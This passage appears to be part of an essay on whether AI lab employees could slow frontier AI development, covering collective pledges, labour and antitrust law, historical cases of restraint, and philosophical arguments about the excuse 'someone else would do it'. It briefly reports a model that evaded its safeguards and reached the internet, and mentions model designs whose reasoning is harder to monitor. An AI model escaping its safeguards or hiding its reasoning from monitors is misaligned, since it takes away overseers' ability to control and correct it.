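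A company can also endorse such tools in principle but prefer weak ones in practice. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under that draft, the government could halt a model's training only by convincing a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would expire after 45 days. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that in November Amodei publicly suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases.

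The US government has done little of what the signatories asked. On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. These could help verify a slowdown, but the accord does not limit the pace of AI development or create new legal requirements. The same day, President Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

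### What a threat to stop would be worth

If all 1,324 signatories left a field of 10,000 researchers, and newcomers made up for a fifth of the lost work, the field would lose about 11% of its human labour. If the pace of progress varies with the square root of that labour, progress would slow by about 5%, a delay of some 20 days for each year they stayed away. The real figure could be much higher because many signatories are senior, though others do no research at all.

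Their bargaining power could be greater than that figure suggests. A lab that loses a tenth of its researchers while its rivals lose none will fall behind, so it has reason to offer a lot to keep them. But this power works on one lab at a time, and the lab can fairly reply that a concession would put a competitor ahead.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a way around that reply. Suppose OpenAI's managers want a new model design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and tell their staff that Anthropic will build it if they don't. The staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If so, employees at both labs can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will build it. The blog acknowledges that this pledge wouldn't bind Meta or DeepSeek, but governments might be able to build on a deal between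 two leading labs.

American labour law would give such a group some protection. Two or more employees who act together over their working conditions are engaged in "concerted activity", and their employer cannot legally dismiss them for it. Some safety demands count as demands about working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on AI systems that would take over researchers' own jobs. A strike over the danger to humanity in general probably would not be protected. The law also excludes supervisors, and a company may hire permanent replacements for strikers. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading researchers are better protected by their scarcity than by the law, although automated AI research could soon end that protection.

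The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the main attempt so far to organise these employees. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), it aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin asked employees who were staying to consider how to use their leverage.

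Employees have won some concessions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions mainly to how quickly the technology was advancing, and executives were also facing a political backlash, so pressure from employees doesn't fully explain these decisions.

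At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations now look false. Whether or not they are true, colleagues who see the dismissals may raise their own thresholds for refusing.

The disagreement inside the labs has since sharpened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that some researchers wanted to pause the training of more powerful models altogether. The concessions employees can plausibly claim still concern lobbying and political money. Executives delayed training, in OpenAI's case after a model evaded its safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

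### Antitrust law, share offerings and Chinese rivals

The Sherman Act bars competing companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could break this rule and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already made such an agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers.

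*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. To trust one another, the labs need to announce that they are willing to slow down if others do, but each announcement gives a plaintiff more evidence of a deal.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, though the lobbyist and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that official guidance from 2014 allows competitors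 to share technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

Astral Codex Ten argues that deals between unions attract less scrutiny than deals between companies, so employees could negotiate agreements that their bosses can't. It concedes that its example may be borderline legal, especially if executives seemed to have arranged it.

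Share offerings discourage employees, as well as companies, from slowing AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown just as Anthropic seemed about to launch one of the largest offerings in history, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* raised the possibility that its bankers would have to lower the price or postpone the sale. Staff who own shares would reduce their own wealth if they refused to work. After an offering, the effect could reverse, because an employee who has sold enough shares to retire can afford to be among the first to stop.

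Chinese labs are the hardest obstacle for American employees to remove, because the employees have no comparable organisation in China to negotiate with. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry and the Global Times both criticised Amodei's September essay. Employees could still press for a delay shorter than the American lead over China, or for safeguards that take little time.

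### When biologists stopped

Biologists have paused research together across borders. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers whose work was not secret complied.

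In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of such work, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The agency relaxed these rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

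The pause was a good example of researchers going first without losing much. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method, were among those who called for it, so they were giving up their own lead. They asked for a delay of months, until a meeting, and it set the field back little. In 1978 scientists at Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, made human insulin in bacteria. Because they had assembled the gene chemically, the strict rules on natural human DNA did not apply to them.

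The pause did not stop secret research. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

### Technologies that people have left alone

Scientists have been able to clone mammals since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, but it is also dangerous and offers most people nothing they want. When Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, they had used more than 60 surrogate mothers to get two healthy animals.

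Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children will inherit, shows how one person can break a shared norm. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it to make babies before researchers had settled safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Colleagues condemned him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no rush of imitators followed. Still, several American startups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing, so the restraint may not last.

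Nuclear power is an example of partial retreat from a technology. Austria finished a power station at Zwentendorf and then voted in 1978 not to switch it on, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Public opposition contributed to the decline, but so did high building costs and cheap coal and gas.

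AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people did not pursue a technology although somebody could have gained a lot from it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, after several children in an early trial developed rheumatic fever. No treaty banned the trials, but most other countries did not run them either.

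Such a list can show that restraint happens, sometimes with terrible consequences, but not how often, because nobody has made a matching list of the temptations people gave in to.

### Does restraint need a substitute?

The founders of Mechanize, who think AI's future is already settled, reply that people hold back from a technology only when it has good substitutes or its advantages come slowly. The table compares this claim with the cases above and with the spread of nuclear weapons, which they would find harder to explain.

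| Technology | What people held back | Quick, decisive advantage? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments, for months | No | None for the deferred experiments |
| Human cloning | Cloned babies | No | Other fertility treatment |
| Germline editing | Nearly all use in babies | No | Testing embryos, for many diseases |
| Nuclear power | Many planned reactors | No | Coal, gas and renewables |
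| Strep A vaccines | Human trials, for decades | No | Antibiotics, where people can get them |
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs in most countries able to build them | Yes | An ally's protection, for some |

The reply fits most of these cases well. None of the first five offered anyone a quick victory over a rival, and only recombinant DNA, where the restraint was brief, had no substitute. The strep A vaccine shows that a large benefit is different from a competitive advantage, since the people who would have gained most lived in poor countries and had no way to punish American regulators for waiting.

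Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. American security guarantees were a kind of substitute for the bomb, so Mechanize's founders could count this as support for their view. But the United States offered those guarantees partly to stop its allies from building bombs, so governments can sometimes create the substitute that makes restraint possible. The case doesn't support the hope that nobody will build a technology, because several countries did build the bomb.

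The reply also rests on very few cases. Suppose there have been five technologies that offered a quick, overwhelming advantage and had no substitute, and all five were built. Even if the chance of lasting restraint had been 45% each time, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five were built (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). Five is an invented number, but any reasonable count would be small.

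AI may not belong on that list. Narrower systems that design drugs or check software could provide many of the benefits that people expect from more general ones, and a general system is less of an advantage if its owner may lose control of it. Mechanize's founders would answer that general systems will outcompete narrow ones. They may be right about much commercial work, in which case narrow systems would survive there only if a law or an agreement protected them.

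Their argument is weakest against a delay. *Pacing the Frontier* called for a way to gain time, and the biologists of 1974 gained some by pausing experiments they intended to resume. The biologists had an easier task because a laboratory that cheated stood to gain a publication, whereas an AI lab might gain a market. But they had to trust each other not to break the pause at an ordinary laboratory bench, while a training run that fills a large data centre is much harder to hide.

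## Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

How much a refusal would change does not settle whether a researcher should refuse. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

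Hinton was right that someone else would have done it in at least one case, since several other people worked out backpropagation independently. But someone with a justification has done nothing wrong, whereas someone with an excuse has done wrong but deserves little or no blame. People who say that somebody else would have done it usually mean it as a justification. They think their work did no harm because the harm would have come anyway. Hinton's use of the word "excuse" suggests that he was not fully convinced by this argument.

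### A chemist whom others would replace

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, and few people would accept it from them. Yet Glover thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, will find the argument very hard to refute.

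Glover thinks the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", fails because a fair version of the question has to describe the scientist's situation fully. If every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, nothing would change. Relying on a version that ignores what other people will do can be disastrous. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

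Glover himself answers by looking for side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, while the person who would have replaced him might not have looked for useful work at all. If he takes the job, the disappointed applicants will complain about the shortage of posts, but refusing on principle may make weapons research slightly less respectable. Refusing also lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Stafforini quotes Glover's line that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

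Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, and Glover calls them spirals. Refusals could start a spiral among scientists too, although nobody can say in advance how many it would take.

However, side effects do not always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Glover accepts the argument for a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, though he adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this. The worry, according to teaching notes from Pomona College (2021), is that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. The excuse is therefore weakest when prominent people use it in public, because a chief executive who says that others would build AI anyway gives thousands of people a reason to carry on. An unknown engineer who privately decides that she makes no difference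 may be right.

### George and the keener rival

Two years before Glover's essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist who would make things worse by refusing a job. The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* sets out the case. George has just finished his doctorate and is in poor health, which limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the work will go ahead anyway, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

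Under utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims for the greatest total well-being, George should take the job because his family would gain and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides his objection into two complaints. The first is that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what other people do, so George would be responsible for the rival's zeal as if it were his own.

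The second complaint concerns integrity, by which Williams meant living by the commitments that make someone the person he is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he tried in much of his work to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values. George's opposition to these weapons is such a value, but utilitarianism treats it as one item in a calculation, to be set aside when someone else's plans change the total. George's supposed duty to do the work he hates therefore grows stronger if his rival is keener to do it.

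Consequentialists reply that other people suffer so that George can avoid taking part in something he thinks is wrong. Glover makes the point with another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers in South America are about to shoot twenty captives. They tell a visitor, Jim, that if he shoots one captive himself, they will free the rest. If Jim simply could not bring himself to do it, Glover would think a good trait had too strong a hold on him. If Jim explained that he had read an article by Williams and had to preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, Glover would think he cared too much about his own virtue. Glover thinks people accept such refusals too easily because they confuse admiring someone's character with approving of what that person does.

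The reply is stronger for Jim than for George. Jim knows that nineteen people will live, but George can only guess how much faster his rival would work. George also reduces the harm only if he is less productive than his rival would be. If he turns out to be just as productive, his salary is the only benefit left.

In a case from the Online Ethics Center, Gerald thinks nobody should use a certain pesticide, and a friend suggests that he take a job developing it and do it badly. He would compromise his integrity twice, by working on the pesticide and by cheating his employer. But according to the page, sabotage sometimes works better than open opposition. Another friend suggests that he might redirect the research instead.

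A cautious engineer at a frontier lab is closer to the second suggestion. She can openly argue for better tests while doing her job well, so she doesn't need to deceive anyone. If the person who would replace her wouldn't argue for them, that counts in favour of her staying. But she would then be claiming to reduce harm, which needs more evidence than claiming to make no difference.

The claim is also easy to abuse, because nearly everyone can think of someone worse. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. If two labs each justify racing by saying the other is less careful, at least one of them is mistaken.

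### What people do together

Some harms are caused by many people who each do very little. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit could take one whole bowl, which would plainly harm the person eating from it, but instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of it.

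His rule applies to a researcher who brings dangerous AI forward by a few minutes, but not to one whose replacement would have done exactly the same thing. An argument in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) might cover that case. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm on its own.

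Parfit needs a rule for who belongs to the group, because otherwise anyone could be included. If the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire did nothing to him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Parfit extends the idea to harms too small to notice. The New Statesman describes his "Harmless Torturers", a thousand people who each press a button that turns up a thousand torture instruments by one step. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but all the victims end up in severe pain. Parfit thinks the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

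A lab's engineers are in a similar position if what they are building is harmful. George's case fits less well. If he takes the job, his rival never works on the weapons, so it is unclear whether the two of them do anything together.

Parfit also describes a case in which someone may act because the harm is already settled. X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit says that Y should do it, and that only X has harmed the man. By the same reasoning, someone may sometimes take part in a harmful project if it is certain to go ahead and taking part does a great deal of good. The harm in George's case is less settled, because his rival can still refuse the job.

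Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine", and that consequentialists never need to appeal to what people do together. Someone deciding what to do can only go by the evidence, so the right choice is the one with the best expected result. He illustrated this with ten miners trapped together by a flood, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third is right because it saves nine on average and the others save five, even though one of the others would certainly save all ten.

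### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies expected results to harms that many people cause. Suppose that a harm of size *H* occurs once 1,000 people take part in some activity, and that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one who tips it. The expected harm of joining is

*H* × 1/1,000 = *H*/1,000

If *H* is 1,000 deaths, joining causes one death on average, though most participants make no difference to the outcome. A well-paid job would not normally justify that.

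If exactly 1,000 people take part, each of them makes a difference, because any of them could have prevented the harm by staying away, but if 1,001 take part, none does. A person's expected effect therefore depends on the chance that exactly 999 others will join. Kagan accepts that someone who knows how many others will take part may know that her own participation is harmless. He thinks such knowledge is rare, so the expected harm of taking part is usually about equal to the average harm per participant.

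Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to put the chance of making a difference far lower. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that buying one shirt won't make Richard print more. Supply chains for meat and electricity have similar slack, which absorbs the effect of a single purchase.

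The next table applies his point to the harm of 1,000 deaths, assuming the number of other participants follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30.

| Expected number of others | Chance that exactly 999 join | Expected deaths from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 in 75 | 13 |
| 1,050 | 1 in 320 | 3 |
| 1,100 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,200 | Less than 1 in 400 billion | Almost none |

When about 1,100 others are likely to take part, the average harm per participant is nearly one death, but the expected harm of joining is a twentieth of a death. When the number of participants is likely to be close to the threshold, the expected harm of joining is much greater than the average. Budolfson is therefore right that no general formula gives the chance of making the difference, because it depends on what a person knows about how far away the threshold is.

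Julia Nefsky also questions whether there is always a threshold. Kagan argues that there must be one, even for the torturers, because a victim who reports no pain when every switch is off and agony when every switch is on must change his answer at some particular switch. Nefsky replies that the boundary may be vague, just as no single grain turns a scattering of sand into a heap. According to the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she also draws on Budolfson's argument about slack. In an earlier post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell replied that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is much the same. That is a good answer to the worry about vagueness, but not to the one about slack.

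A lab with many equally good applicants has plenty of slack, so Budolfson's argument supports an ordinary engineer there who says her refusal would change little. It gives less support to someone with rare skills, or to anyone who knows little about who would replace her. Even for the ordinary engineer, a small chance of making a difference may matter if enough is at stake. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

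Suppose a disaster would kill eight billion people, and someone raises its probability by one in a billion by joining a lab. The expected harm is eight deaths. If she instead lowers the probability by that much, joining saves eight lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, or even be sure whether it is an increase. So although a tiny effect can matter morally, she can't use this calculation to decide whether to take the job.

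### Taking part without making a difference

Other philosophers think people can be answerable for a harm even if they made it no more likely and no worse. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz considers the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown. Kutz holds each of them accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in causing it.

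Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that the airmen have a lasting moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa does not have. They owe regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. An airman who said he didn't care, because the same number would have died without him, would be missing something important.

On Kutz's account, being replaceable is no excuse. An engineer who knowingly helps to build a harmful system shares responsibility for it, however quickly the lab could have replaced her. But she has to be taking part in the project that does the harm. Hinton published ideas that others may misuse for purposes he does not share, so the account applies less clearly to him than to someone who works on a weapon.

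Kutz also leaves open what someone should do when a replacement would be worse. George could reasonably take the job to slow the research and still be accountable for the weapons he helped to make. That accountability gives him a reason to keep checking whether he is slowing the research, and to leave if he isn't.

Politicians use the same excuse to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments, saying that the victims would be no better off without the sale. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and holds that it often fails, because a sale can do harm through what it expresses. A respected scientist who joins a lab may similarly signal approval of its plans, even if she adds nothing to its work.

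### When everyone relies on the same excuse

The excuse treats other people's willingness to do the work as something the speaker can't change, but that willingness may depend on the same excuse. Suppose a field has 1,000 posts and 1,500 qualified people. Of those people, 400 would do the work whatever anyone else did. The other 1,100 think the work is harmful and are willing to do it only because they believe someone else would if they didn't.

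The 400 keen people and 600 of the reluctant ones fill the posts, leaving 500 reluctant people in the queue. Each of the 600 can truthfully say that someone would replace her. But if all 1,100 reluctant people stopped using the excuse, 600 posts would be empty, at least until the labs found other recruits. For those posts, "someone else would do it" is a self-fulfilling prophecy, true only because so many people believe it.

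If 1,400 of the 1,500 were keen, the reasoning would not be circular, because the labs could fill every post without the reluctant people. George's reasoning wasn't circular either, because his rival was keen. Whether AI researchers' reasoning is circular depends on how many of their possible replacements would do the work without the excuse, and nobody has counted them.

Even if a reluctant engineer recognizes that the excuse is circular, someone in the queue will still take her job if she resigns alone. Parfit discusses a simple two-person version of her problem, which has the structure of an assurance game. If both people settle for the second-best result, each has made the best choice given the other's, but they could have done better together.

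In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that someone in this position should ask whether she belongs to a group that could have done better, and whether she could have persuaded it to. His later change of mind does not undermine this advice, because trying to persuade colleagues is an individual act with its own expected results. So even if the engineer has no duty to resign alone, she may have a duty to find out whether her colleagues would refuse with her.

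She could use the same excuse here and decide that one more name won't matter. Nye (2024) counts labour organising among the cases where enough contributions bring a benefit, although each seems unlikely to make a difference. But the excuse is weaker here than for resigning alone. She gives up little by signing a conditional pledge, so even a small chance that her name will be decisive may make signing worthwhile.
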